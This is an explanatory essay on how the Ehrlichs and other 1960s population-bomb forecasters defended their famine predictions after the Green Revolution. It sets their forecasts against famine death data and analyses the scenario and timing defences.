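# How population-bomb forecasters defended their predictions after the Green Revolution

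## The famine forecasts of the 1960s and what happened instead

In the late 1960s several writers, most of them American, forecast that the world's population would soon outgrow its food supply, causing famine on an unprecedented scale. The two best-known forecasts were *Famine, 1975!* (1967), by William and Paul Paddock, and *The Population Bomb* (1968), which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne. Famines in the 1970s and 1980s killed a few million people, rather than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast, and over the following decades the share of people who were hungry fell. For the next half-century the Ehrlichs and their allies argued, on several grounds, that their message was still valid.

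### Malthus and two failed monsoons

The underlying argument comes from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist. In 1798 he reasoned that an unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while food production grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), as a historian summarizes it in The Conversation. Population would therefore outgrow the food supply, so something has to hold it down to the number that the food can support. Either people have fewer children, which Malthus called a preventive check, or more people die, which he called a positive check. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) quotes him describing the last of the positive checks as "gigantic inevitable famine".

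For a century and a half after Malthus, farm output kept ahead of population. Neo-Malthusians hold that this cannot last, and that population will outrun food or resources unless people limit births. In the 1960s they could also point out that medicine and insecticides had cut death rates in poor countries within a few years, while birth rates had not fallen. Ehrlich gave the example of Ceylon, where the death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954, largely because DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and many poor countries were growing faster than that.

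India looked like the place where the famine forecasts would come true first. *Drought not a big calamity in India anymore*, from the economics column Swaminomics, reports that even after the good monsoon of 1964–65 the country took 7 million tonnes of food aid, equal to about 8 percent of its own grain crop. The Globalist recounts that when a reporter asked an Indian official about the nation's grain stocks, the official said they were in the elevators of Kansas.

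India's rains failed in 1965 and 1966. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in Italy to the Department of State*, Orville Freeman, the US Secretary of Agriculture, told President Lyndon Johnson that this was the century's most serious drought. He expected a grain crop of 88 million tons to shrink by at least 10 million, cutting consumption from 174 kilograms a head to 152, and he thought the prediction of "substantial starvation" was valid. The crop fell further than that, by about a fifth. The United States sent more than 600 shiploads of grain, and The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine* puts the shipments at roughly a fifth of the 1965 American wheat harvest.

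Mass starvation did not follow. In Bihar, the state at the centre of the crisis, officials recorded almost no extra deaths. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later judged the official records too deficient to settle the matter, and Our World in Data leaves Bihar off its list of famines because it lacks a usable figure. Still, people writing about food in 1967 saw that India, with some 500 million people, had relied on another country's surplus to get through the previous two years.

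### What the forecasters wrote

The Paddocks' book appeared in 1967 (the Ehrlichs' 2009 bibliography misdates it to 1964). *A Matter of Fertility*, a 1969 review by the statistician Bruce Trumbo, laid out its argument step by step. Poor countries had exploding populations and static agriculture, and several of them would reach a food crisis by 1975. They would be unable to pay for the imports they needed, so they would depend on charity, which would have to come as wheat. Only four countries grew a significant surplus of wheat, and of those only the United States had a history of giving it away. American farmers could not feed everyone even if they planted every acre they had, so the United States would have to choose whom to feed.

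The Paddocks borrowed triage from military medicine to decide which countries should get food aid. They sorted countries into those that could not be saved, those that would struggle but survive without aid, and those that aid would save. They put India in the first group and Pakistan in the last.

Trumbo noticed that the whole argument assumed that poor countries could not slow their population growth and that scientists could not find new food in time. He also noticed that the brothers had extended a graph of food per person beyond 1965 with a steep drop that no data supported. He still thought the central theme plausible enough to take seriously, as many educated readers did.

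Ehrlich, an entomologist by training, wrote faster and reached far more people. David Brower of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, wanted a book out before the 1968 election, and Paul Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, produced a first draft in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Only Paul's name went on the cover, because the publisher believed single-author books got more attention. The book sold over two million copies.

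The prologue of *The Population Bomb* begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicts that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that this will happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He also makes a forecast that is easier to check, that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Later in the book he is less definite about dates. He writes that if the pessimists are right, massive famines will come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and he thinks most of the evidence supports them.

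Ehrlich wrote that at least 3.5 million people were already starving to death each year, a "mere handful" compared with the number who would starve in the next decade. He mocked an Indian official's hope that the country would feed itself by 1971, and said he had never met an informed person who shared it. He quoted the experts Raymond Ewell, who did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and Louis Bean, who believed that the country's grain production could not exceed 93 to 95 million tons for the time being.

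The forecasts also differed in whether they were conditional. Time reported that the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow foresaw rich countries "surrounded by a sea of famine" before 2000 unless the world took on the large tasks of providing massive aid, improving farming in poor countries and slowing population growth. Ehrlich opened his book with an unconditional prediction, ruling out any crash program that could stop the famines, though he attached disclaimers to the imagined futures later in the book.

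Not everyone was pessimistic. Trumbo mentions the demographer Dudley Kirk, who already saw signs of falling birth rates in some poor countries. Ehrlich called people who greeted such signs with enthusiasm "professional optimists."

### How the yields rose

William Gaud, who ran the American foreign aid agency, coined the name "Green Revolution" in March 1968, two months before *The Population Bomb* went on sale. The name refers to the increase in wheat and rice yields that short-stemmed varieties, fertiliser and irrigation produced from the 1960s onward. The three depend on one another because of the plant's shape.

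Wheat makes more grain when given more nitrogen. But traditional varieties had tall stems that toppled in wind or rain when the ears were heavy, which farmers call lodging. Fallen grain rots, or the harvester misses it. Past a modest dose, fertiliser could leave farmers with less to sell, so they had little reason to buy more.

Breeders kept wheat from falling over under heavy ears by giving it a short, stiff stem, using dwarfing genes from a Japanese wheat called Norin 10. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed these genes into wheats that resisted rust, a fungal disease. The shorter plants also put less of their growth into straw and more into grain. Borlaug had been raising two generations a year at sites far apart in latitude, which unintentionally eliminated plants that would flower only at a particular day length. As a result, wheat bred in Mexico could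 grow in the Punjab. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did much the same for rice, releasing its short variety IR8 in 1966.

Heavy use of fertiliser was now worthwhile, provided the crop had water when it needed it. Wells and canals supplied the water in northwestern India. Many of the new varieties also ripened sooner, leaving time for a second crop on the same field.

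Farmers would have received none of this without government support. Time reported that Chidambaram Subramaniam, India's food minister, came to Washington during the drought and promised that the next five-year plan would put $11 billion into fertiliser, machinery, irrigation and better seed, to raise farm output by nearly half by 1971. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat, and the state guaranteed farmers a price for what they grew. Under what The Globalist calls the "short-tether policy", Johnson also tied American grain to Indian progress on farm reform.

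India's wheat harvest nearly doubled in six years, according to government statistics. Farmers harvested 12.3 million tonnes in 1964–65, the best year before the droughts, and 10.4 million in 1965–66. They harvested 16.5 million in the spring of 1968, when Ehrlich's book came out, and 23.8 million in 1970–71. Over the six years, yield per hectare rose by about 43 percent and the area under wheat by about 36 percent, so better plants account for only a little more than half of the gain. India now grows more than 110 million tonnes of wheat a year.

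India's total food grain production outpaced its population by less than wheat production did. Between 1964–65 and 1970–71, total production rose by about a fifth, from about 89 million tonnes to 108 million, while the population grew by roughly a seventh. But 108 million tonnes was well above Bean's ceiling. American grain aid stopped in 1972, and though India bought grain abroad again after bad harvests in the mid-1970s, it did feed nearly 200 million more people by 1980.

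The forecasters knew about the new seeds but misjudged how much they would produce and how soon. Ehrlich mentions them as a hopeful sign, though he says nobody could yet evaluate their potential. According to The PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks also knew of Borlaug's wheat but thought it would contribute too little to save India.

### Famines and hunger since 1970

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing famine from chronic undernourishment, both of which are called hunger. A famine is a food crisis that sharply raises the death rate in a particular place and period. The classification UN agencies use today sets three thresholds for famine: at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of people are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day. Chronic undernourishment is a long-term diet too poor for a normal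 active life. It also kills many people, mostly small children and mostly through infections that a well-fed child would survive, but these deaths continue year after year without any crisis to report.

For famine, Our World in Data lists a low, high and midpoint estimate of the deaths in each event. Adding the midpoints, and splitting by year any famine that runs across two decades, gives these totals:

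| Decade | Famine deaths (millions) | Largest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 5.3 | India |
| 1910s | 2.7 | Germany, Persia, Ottoman lands |
| 1920s | 16.0 | Soviet Union, China |
| 1930s | 12.2 | Soviet Union, China |
| 1940s | 18.6 | Wartime Europe and Asia, Henan, Bengal |
| 1950s | 8.9 | China |
| 1960s | 16.6 | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | 3.4 | Cambodia, Bangladesh |
| 1980s | 1.3 | Ethiopia, Sudan |
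| 1990s | 1.5 | Congo, North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | 2.8 | Congo |
| 2010–2016 | 0.3 | Somalia |

These numbers are rough. Estimates of deaths in the Chinese famine of 1959–61 alone range from 15 to 33 million. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes a "remarkable lapse" in studies of famine deaths from the 1960s to the 1990s, especially in Africa. The economist Stephen Devereux, cited in Smithsonian Magazine, separately counted four or five million deaths in the 1970s. Even if the error were large, there would still be a drop in famine deaths after the 1960s.

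Famines have become only slightly less frequent, but they kill far fewer people. World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about five new great famines per decade before 1950 and about four since, defining a great famine as one that kills 100,000 people or more. Famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Deaths have recently risen again, with over a million from 2020 to 2023, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

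The causes of the famines that did occur, like the death tolls, fit the forecasts poorly. Civil war caused the famine in Biafra from 1968 to 1970, and Khmer Rouge rule and a Vietnamese invasion led to the one in Cambodia in 1979. Those two famines account for more than half of the 1970s total. Drought struck Ethiopia in 1972–75 and again in 1983–85, the second time during a civil war. War also drove the famines in Mozambique and southern Sudan. When drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, the government employed as many as five million people on public works at one time. Scholars still dispute whether the death rate rose there; the table includes the higher estimate of 130,000 deaths.

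Bangladesh in 1974, a very poor and crowded country hit by a flood, came closest to what Ehrlich and the Paddocks had in mind. Yet food available per person did not fall that year. Prices soared because traders and households expected a shortage, and the poor could no longer afford food. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Data Matters!* (2025) finds human causes behind the great majority of famines since 1870 and no simple link between famine and population growth. So the forecasts were wrong about both how much farmers could grow and what makes people starve.

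Chronic undernourishment fell more slowly. Around 1968, about one person in four was hungry, according to a UN figure cited by Smithsonian Magazine. That figure is less reliable than later ones because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has tracked the measure only since 1975, according to Carbon Brief's *UN report*. FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 7.8 percent, or 645 million people, with a range of 608 to 696 million. The rate was 8.6 percent in 2022, according to UN News's *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). In FAO's accounts, food supply per person rose from about 2,360 kilocalories a day in the mid-1960s to about 2,800 in the late 1990s, while the population grew by more than two-thirds.

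The world death rate fell, although Ehrlich had also predicted that it would rise. By UN estimates, it was about 13 per thousand a year in the late 1960s and about 10 by the early 1980s, and it is below 8 now.

In the comparison most favorable to the forecast, it was too high by a factor of 40. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million deaths in the 1970s, and the highest of the counts above is 5 million.

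Deaths from chronic undernourishment are too few to close the gap. Ehrlich's own figure of 3.5 million starvation deaths a year comes to 35 million over the decade. The Conversation later gave a similar figure of 8,500 young children a day, or about 3 million a year. At either rate, it would take more than half a century to reach 200 million deaths, and Ehrlich had forecast a surge above the existing toll within ten years. A surge of that size would have shown up in the world death rate.

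The forecasters and their defenders had other answers, which they developed over the following decades:

- The passages that critics quote were scenarios, stories told to aid thinking, and the authors never asserted them as what would happen.
- The forecast was early, and the famines are still on their way.
- The Green Revolution bought time by using up soil, groundwater and fossil fuel, and the gains are temporary.
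- The warning worked: it alarmed people into having fewer children, and so prevented what it foretold.
- Famine was only one symptom, and the real test is the damage a growing population does to the environment as a whole.

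## Were the 1968 forecasts predictions or scenarios?

The defence that critics have mistaken stories for predictions depends on a distinction between three kinds of statement about the future.

A prediction is a statement that something will happen by a given date, whatever anyone does, and it fails if the event does not happen by then. A conditional forecast is a statement that something will happen if a stated condition holds. It fails only if the condition holds and the event does not happen, and it goes untested if the condition never holds. A scenario is a description of a possible future, meant to aid thinking rather than to assert what will happen. Events cannot refute a scenario, since many possible things never happen, but they can refute a claim its author makes about a group of scenarios, such as that the mildest one is the best anyone can hope for.

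C. P. Snow made a conditional forecast, warning of a "sea of famine" unless the world took on three large tasks: giving aid to poor countries, growing more food, and having fewer children. Time's *A State of Siege* reported that the aid he had in mind might come to 20 percent of the rich countries' national product for 15 years. Snow doubted that they would give this much, and their aid stayed below 1 percent. The sea of famine still did not appear, so read strictly, the conditional forecast failed. A more generous reader could point out that poor countries made real progress on the other two tasks.

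### The disclaimer on page 72

Paul and Anne Ehrlich's fullest defence of *The Population Bomb* is *The Population Bomb Revisited*, an essay they published in 2009 in the *Electronic Journal of Sustainable Development*. They concede that the famines were smaller than they had expected from reading the agricultural literature, that the Green Revolution raised harvests faster than they and many experts had thought likely, and that hunger caused no general rise in the death rate. They still defend the book's message as more important in 2009 than in 1968, and they think the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic".

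The Ehrlichs call the scenarios their biggest tactical error. They admit that the stories were "way off", especially in timing, but they object to critics who score them as failed predictions, because the book told readers on page 72 that they were not predictions. (John Holdren, a physicist who often wrote with Ehrlich, has defended forecasts of his own in the same way.)

Ehrlich introduces three scenarios in the second chapter, calls them hypothetical, and tells readers that "these are just possibilities, not predictions". He is sure, he adds, that none of them "will come true as stated". The Ehrlichs quote this in 2009 but leave out the rest of the sentence, in which he writes that the stories describe "the kinds of disasters that will occur" in the coming "famine decades". In the full sentence, Ehrlich predicts disasters of this kind, though not the specific events in the scenarios.

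Ehrlich had good reason to disown the plots of his three scenarios. In the first, food riots break out in China, India and Brazil, a war in Thailand turns nuclear, and fallout from Chinese bombs set off at sea kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, famine spreads across three continents, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, and a thermonuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent surviving creatures. In the third, which Ehrlich presents as the cheerful one, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt in 1974, an imaginary Pope Pius XIII blesses contraception and abortion, and the rich countries plan a joint program of aid and birth control to start in 1985, when "the major die-back will be over".

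Ehrlich shouldn't be faulted because China never bombed the Pacific coast, which was a detail in a scenario. But all three of his scenarios include mass hunger in Asia, and after the third he steps outside the story to comment on it. He says it assumes that perhaps half a billion people will starve, then challenges readers to come up with a more optimistic scenario, ruling out any that begins with spaceships bringing food parcels. He is claiming that half a billion deaths is about the best outcome a realistic person could imagine. The disclaimer does not cover that claim, and events in the 1970s and 1980s refuted it.

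### What Ehrlich asserted elsewhere in the book

The opening lines come some sixty pages before the disclaimer and are not part of any scenario. Ehrlich writes there that the deaths will happen "in spite of any crash programs", which makes the forecast unconditional. He does allow that dramatic efforts to grow more food could save many lives. So the exact toll depended on what people did, but he predicted hundreds of millions of deaths and a higher world death rate in any case.

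He repeats the forecast in the first chapter, where he admits that the scale of the famines is hard to guess and then writes, "But there will be famines." He also explicitly labels a claim as his own prediction in a sentence that begins "I predict", which says that soils will deteriorate faster as the food crisis gets worse. *Earth Read-Out*, a column in the underground newspaper *Fifth Estate*, quotes that sentence. The columnist described the book's three scenarios as scenarios and distinguished them from the prediction.

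Ehrlich's policy advice is even harder to reconcile with the claim that the book described only possibilities. He saw "no rational choice" except some form of the Paddocks' triage, and if the Paddocks had classed India correctly, that meant sending India no more food. He could defend this only if famine there could not be prevented, because a government that thought famine was only possible would have good reason to keep shipping wheat.

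Ehrlich's last chapter is called "What If I'm Wrong?", and a defender could cite it as proof of modesty. Ehrlich grants that he and those who agree with him may be "just plain wrong", though he finds this highly unlikely. By allowing that he could be wrong, he also treats his forecasts as assertions. He then adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer who is mistaken loses nothing. Limiting births, he argues, saves the world if the alarm was justified and still leaves people better fed and happier if it was false. The wager leaves out the harm to people on whom governments would impose the measures, which elsewhere in the book include denying food aid and pressing India to sterilise every father of three or more children.

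The forecast also appears in the book's appendix, again without being labeled a scenario. There Ehrlich reprints several letters sent to public figures to urge action on population. The first, which he prints without correction, is addressed to the president of the Lutheran Church in America and says that only a miracle, continuing for years, could keep 500 million people from starving in the next ten or fifteen years.

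One could also read the whole book as campaign literature. It was meant to influence an election, and David Brower, who commissioned it, called it "a first-rate battle tract", according to Smithsonian Magazine. People forgive exaggeration in a tract, but this is not the defence the Ehrlichs make, and it is less comfortable for Ehrlich because it means he stated as certain what he thought was only likely.

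### The revised edition

Ehrlich published a revised edition in 1971, with updated facts and about 30 percent new material. He kept the phrase about crash programs in the opening but changed the dates and numbers. VOA News' *Author of 'The Population Bomb' Revisits Predictions 40 Years Later* quotes the new figures for current deaths.

| | First edition, 1968 | Revised edition, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
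| When hundreds of millions will starve | the 1970s | the 1970s and 1980s |
| People starving to death now | at least 3.5 million a year | at least 10 million a year |
| When that number will look like "a mere handful" | in a decade or so | before the end of the century |

Within three years, Ehrlich had doubled the time allowed for the famines and nearly tripled his figure for the number of people already starving. Both changes made the forecast harder to prove wrong. They also count against the scenario defence, because he would have had no need to postpone famines he never expected to happen.

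### Articles and interviews, 1967 to 1971

In December 1967, before the book came out, Ehrlich gave a wider window in the British magazine *New Scientist*, placing the famines between 1970 and 1985. There, too, he plainly stated what would happen.

Ehrlich's critics have not always been careful with his later articles. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* quotes two magazine pieces as though they were the same kind of writing. One is "Eco-Catastrophe!", which Reason places in an Earth Day issue of *Ramparts*, though the magazine first ran it in September 1969. It begins as a story about the death of the oceans in 1979, but Reason quotes from a later part, where Ehrlich writes in his own voice and does not label his claims a scenario. He writes that most of the people who will die in "the greatest cataclysm in the history of man" have already been born. Some experts, he says, expect enormous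 famines by 1975, while the "more optimistic" ones expect food and population to collide in the 1980s. He mentions no expert who expects no collision.

The other piece, "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.", appeared in *The Progressive* in April 1970. Its invented narrator, writing in 2000, describes a "Great Die-Off" that killed 4 billion people, 65 million of them Americans, between 1980 and 1989. *Reason* wrongly says that Ehrlich was "assuring readers" of this. An article carried by the Pulitzer Center is even less accurate, presenting the 65 million as a forecast of American famine deaths in the 1970s. The Ehrlichs' complaint is fair here, and anyone who cites the 65 million as a failed prediction has made the mistake they describe.

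Ehrlich's television remarks were more clearly predictions. In an interview with the American network CBS, he said, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come," and explained that he meant "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". The Pulitzer Center's article dates the remark to 1970, while Retro Report, which made a documentary about the book, labels the clip 1979. The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1994, and the planet continued to support a growing population after both. Ehrlich also said there were fair odds that "England will not exist in the year 2000". One miss cannot refute a forecast made at roughly even odds, though it does count against the forecaster's judgment.

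When Retro Report put the record to him decades later, Ehrlich answered that critics pick out "these little stories that won't come true" and then declare him wrong. The description fits the Thai war and the Great Die-Off. It does not fit the prologue, the *New Scientist* article or the CBS interview. Nor did the Ehrlichs themselves always talk this way. In a Publishers Weekly interview about forty years after the book, Paul said that the Green Revolution had succeeded beyond what they expected and that famines had been smaller, and Anne said, "We predicted that the population would double by 2003". (It doubled around 2011.)

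Ehrlich has also described the book's content in much milder terms. PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site, reproduces a reply in which he admits that some of what he wrote had not "come to pass". He says his "basic claims" were that population growth was a major problem, and adds that 58 academies of science had since agreed. They had, but their agreement is no evidence for the famine forecast that made the book famous, because a person can believe that population growth is a major problem without expecting famine.

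### The appeal to agricultural experts

Ehrlich told VOA News in 2006 that his forecast came from agricultural scientists, who were warning him in 1968 of famines and hundreds of millions of deaths. The 2009 essay says more mildly that the authors' reading of the farm literature misled them. If this is true, it is a reason to blame them less, but it doesn't make the forecast a scenario rather than a prediction.

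The two experts whom Ehrlich quotes at length on India made narrower forecasts than his. Raymond Ewell doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, but thought it could by 2000 and "maybe" by 1990. Louis Bean gave odds of two to one that India's grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. In the quoted passages, neither man forecast hundreds of millions of deaths.

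Ehrlich also quoted a more optimistic expert, Lester Brown, who then ran the American government's agricultural development service. Brown reported that farmers had planted some 16 million acres with the new grain varieties in 1967–68 and that the area might double the following year. He listed obstacles, including scarce credit, limited irrigation and falling prices, but warned against overestimating them and hoped for an agricultural revolution in Asia. "I hope he is right," Ehrlich wrote. He then turned to William Paddock, a plant pathologist who had co-written *Famine, 1975!* and who feared that unknown diseases would strike varieties planted after so little testing. Ehrlich concluded that, until the new seeds were proven, "we would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates".

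Planning for the gloomier estimate is sensible, since a government that stores grain against a bad harvest loses little if the harvest is good. But being cautious is not evidence that the estimate is right. The experts disagreed, and Ehrlich explained that he chose the gloomier estimate for safety's sake, yet he presented it as what was going to happen.

### The claim that 300 million people did die

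In their 2009 essay, the Ehrlichs also argue that the deaths largely took place. They write that perhaps 300 million people have died of hunger and hunger-related disease since 1968. Ehrlich had earlier put the number who had starved at "conservatively 200 million", in a 2005 letter to the *New York Times* that Reason quotes. In 2006 he told VOA News that ten to fifteen million people were dying each year because they lacked an adequate diet. At that rate, between 380 and 570 million people would have died since the book appeared.

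The death totals vary so much because they depend on how many deaths from infection one blames on poor diet. Ehrlich was already counting this way in 1968, when he explained that starving people often die of some disease as they weaken, and that such deaths go unnoticed. An appalling toll in the hundreds of millions over four decades is plausible.

In 2006 Ehrlich called the hunger deaths that did occur "a dispersed famine", but they differ from what he forecast. *The Population Bomb* had already counted dispersed deaths, at 3.5 million a year, and forecast famines in addition to them.

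The rates do not match either. The forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s implies at least 20 million a year, whereas the essay's 300 million over 41 years is about 7 million a year. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people, so Ehrlich's 3.5 million deaths came to one per thousand. If that rate had stayed the same while the population grew to 6.8 billion, about 210 million people would have died by 2009, so his "conservatively 200 million" is roughly what one would expect if the risk of dying of hunger had not risen. If one starts from the revised edition's 10 million a year, an unchanged death rate per person would have meant well over 500 million deaths, and the essay's 300 million would mean that the risk had fallen by almost half.

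Ehrlich expected people to starve because farmers could not grow enough food. By 2006 he was telling VOA News that the obstacle was distribution, and that he worried there would be too little food to distribute in the future.

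## The claim to have been early, not wrong

When Ehrlich told VOA News in 2006 that food might run short in the future, he was also defending his forecast on another ground, that the famines were late and would still come. The psychologist Philip Tetlock counts this timing defence among what he calls belief-system defences, arguments that protect a theory from the failure of a forecast based on it. It has these premises:

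1. On a finite planet, a growing population must eventually outrun its food supply.
2. That mechanism is still at work.
3. Something delayed the famines, so the forecasters were mistaken only about the date.

From these the defender concludes that the forecast still stands, and that people should heed it now as they should have in 1968.

In Retro Report's documentary, Ehrlich defends the first premise with the usual argument that a finite planet cannot support infinite population growth. That is true, but growth can end because couples have fewer children, as well as because people starve. Famine follows only if births do not fall in time. The assumption that they will not looks weaker than it did in 1968, when the world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year. It is now growing by less than 1 percent.

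The Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted famine in the 1970s because they judged that harvests could not rise fast enough and that births would not fall fast enough. If the date was wrong, at least one of those judgements was wrong too, so the date cannot be changed without changing the rest of the forecast, contrary to the third premise. Their advice to stop food aid to India also depended on the date, because a famine at some unknown time could not justify it.

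The defence also removes the deadline from the prediction. "There will be a catastrophic famine by 1985" is false if 1985 ends without one, but no date can disprove "There will be a catastrophic famine some day", because the famine could always come later. The fact that no one has disproved the undated claim since 1968 is therefore no evidence for it. Most optimists could accept it anyway, since over enough centuries a war or volcanic eruption may well cause such a famine.

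### How much a missed date should count

Stewart Brand, a student of Ehrlich's who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, organised a public fast by 60 people over population growth but later changed his mind. In Retro Report's film, he asks how many years must pass without the world ending before people decide that their reason for expecting the end was wrong.

Probability theory gives an answer, though it depends on what one believed at the start. Take two hypotheses. On the first, the chance of a catastrophic famine is 10 percent every year, and on the second it is 1 percent. Suppose someone thinks them equally likely. A year without famine has a probability of 0.90 on the first hypothesis and 0.99 on the second, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. After 20 quiet years the first hypothesis has a probability of

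0.90²⁰ / (0.90²⁰ + 0.99²⁰) = 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.818) ≈ 13 percent.

| Years without famine | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 10% | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 1% | Probability of the 10% hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 13% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% | 2% |
| 58 | 0.2% | 56% | 0.4% |

The first year without catastrophe lowers the probability of the forecaster's hypothesis only from 50 to 48 percent, so a forecaster whose famine is a year or two late can reasonably ask for patience. After 58 such years, the time between *The Population Bomb* and 2026, the probability is close to zero. The competing hypothesis still implies serious danger, because a 1 percent yearly risk adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century.

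The result depends on the starting belief. Someone who was 95 percent sure of the first hypothesis would still give it 74 percent after 20 quiet years, but only 7 percent after 58. But Ehrlich's wording implies a yearly risk higher than 10 percent. He said massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's". If "certainly" means a 95 percent chance within 15 years, the yearly risk is about 18 percent, and someone who began at even odds would give that hypothesis 2 percent after 20 quiet years.

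The forecasters' defence is strongest if the risk of famine rises over time, and an ecologist has reason to think it can. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. There were about 6,000 by 1963, and nearly all of them starved the next winter. The herd had been eating lichen faster than it grew, so nineteen years without a famine had not made it any safer.

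Suppose the yearly risk of famine starts at 0.1 percent and rises by a tenth of a point each year, reaching 2 percent in year 20 and 10 percent in year 100. The chance of 20 years without famine is then 81 percent, against 82 percent if the risk is a constant 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would therefore still think so, or very nearly, after 20 years without famine. After 58 such years, they would give the rising risk a probability of only 24 percent, so a long enough wait does count as evidence against it.

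This version of the claim fits what happened in the 1970s only because it put the chance of famine in that decade at about one in twenty. A forecaster who believed that in 1968 could not have written that hundreds of millions of people were going to starve.

### Ehrlich's later statements on timing

In the Retro Report film, which the *New York Times* ran in 2015, Ehrlich says that ecologists think about timing in a "very, very different" way from ordinary people. Econlib (2015), an economics blog, quotes the remark at greater length. Critics had reminded him that he once said he would bet that England would not exist in 2000. He replied that England did exist in 2000, but "that was only 14 years ago".

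Econlib objected that if this excuse were allowed, nobody could ever be wrong. In the comments, the economist Don Boudreaux asked whether "the year 2000" means something different to ecologists. Another reader, who knew several geologists, wrote that they think in millions of years and have no trouble translating. Ecologists may well be right to think in centuries about extinction or forest recovery, but Ehrlich gave dates that any reader would understand, in a mass-market paperback and on television, because he wanted people to act before those dates.

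Elsewhere in the film he says there are things he would not write today, and that he had "expressed more certainty" to get people to act. He thereby admits that he overstated how sure he was, which goes further than the scenario defence. He still denies that the book's language was too apocalyptic, and says he would be more apocalyptic now.

Ehrlich returned to timescales in a Climate One interview, *The Population Bomb, 50 Years Later* (2018). The interviewer pointed out that people had recently predicted a peak in oil supply, and that fracking had then made oil abundant. "What about 10 years from now," Ehrlich answered, adding that ecologists and evolutionary biologists look at timescales very differently. Oil companies ordinarily plan ten years ahead, so his reply depends little on the ecologist's longer view.

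In the same interview, he said that he and Anne had known about the Green Revolution's technology and had worried mainly about how fast it could spread, and that people had underestimated the brilliance of many subsistence farmers. So by his own account he was wrong about how quickly poor farmers could raise their harvests, which was the main question in dispute in 1968.

He then made a new forecast, saying that he and his close colleagues believed the world was "headed for some form of a collapse in the next few decades". He made nearly the same forecast at the age of 90, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 1 January 2023. According to Rev's *Scientists Say Earth is Currently Experiencing a Sixth Mass Extinction Transcript*, he told the reporter Scott Pelley that he was still alarmed, and that he and most of his colleagues expected the next few decades to be "the end of the kind of civilization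 we're used to".

| Date of statement | What Ehrlich expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Massive famines | The early 1980s |
| December 1970 | Things no longer "holding together", if population growth and pollution continued | "another decade or so" |
| 1970 or 1979 (sources differ) | "The end" | Within 15 years |
| 2018 | "Some form of a collapse" | The next few decades |
| January 2023 | The end of civilisation as people know it | The next few decades |

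Over half a century, the predicted deadline moved from 10 or 15 years away to a few decades away. The predicted event also grew vaguer. Demographers can count famine deaths, but people could argue for years over whether "the kind of civilization we're used to" had ended.

### The dispute over "premature"

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. In the subheading of its obituary, the *Times* wrote that he had "faced criticism when his predictions proved premature". Lawrence Journal-World's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about almost everything* quotes this wording and objects to it. Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2026) quotes the body of the obituary, where the *Times* recalled that people had celebrated the book as "a prescient warning" and attributed the later criticism to "conservatives and academic rivals".

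The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. The data scientist John Aziz, one of several critics quoted in The Blaze's *NYT is getting crushed online for downplaying infamous 'population bomb' false alarm* (2026), wrote, "They were not premature. They were wrong." Cafe Hayek's *Premature????* (2026) made the point by listing events that had not yet happened when Ehrlich wrote, including the moon landing, Watergate and the break-up of the Beatles. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* complained that "premature" implies he only got the timing wrong.

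The *Times* called Ehrlich's prediction of famine premature, which implies that the famine would come later than he expected. No famine on the scale he described had come by March 2026, so the *Times* could be right only if one is still on its way.

Genetic Literacy Project (2026) argued from the trend in famine deaths. It counted 29.7 million deaths in large famines in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, and the death rate fell by about 99 percent. Its figure for the 1960s is well above the midpoint total of 16.6 million, but the fall is steep with either figure. This trend is better evidence than the passing of a forecast's deadline. If population growth were bringing the world closer to mass famine, one would expect famine deaths to have risen as the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, but they fell.

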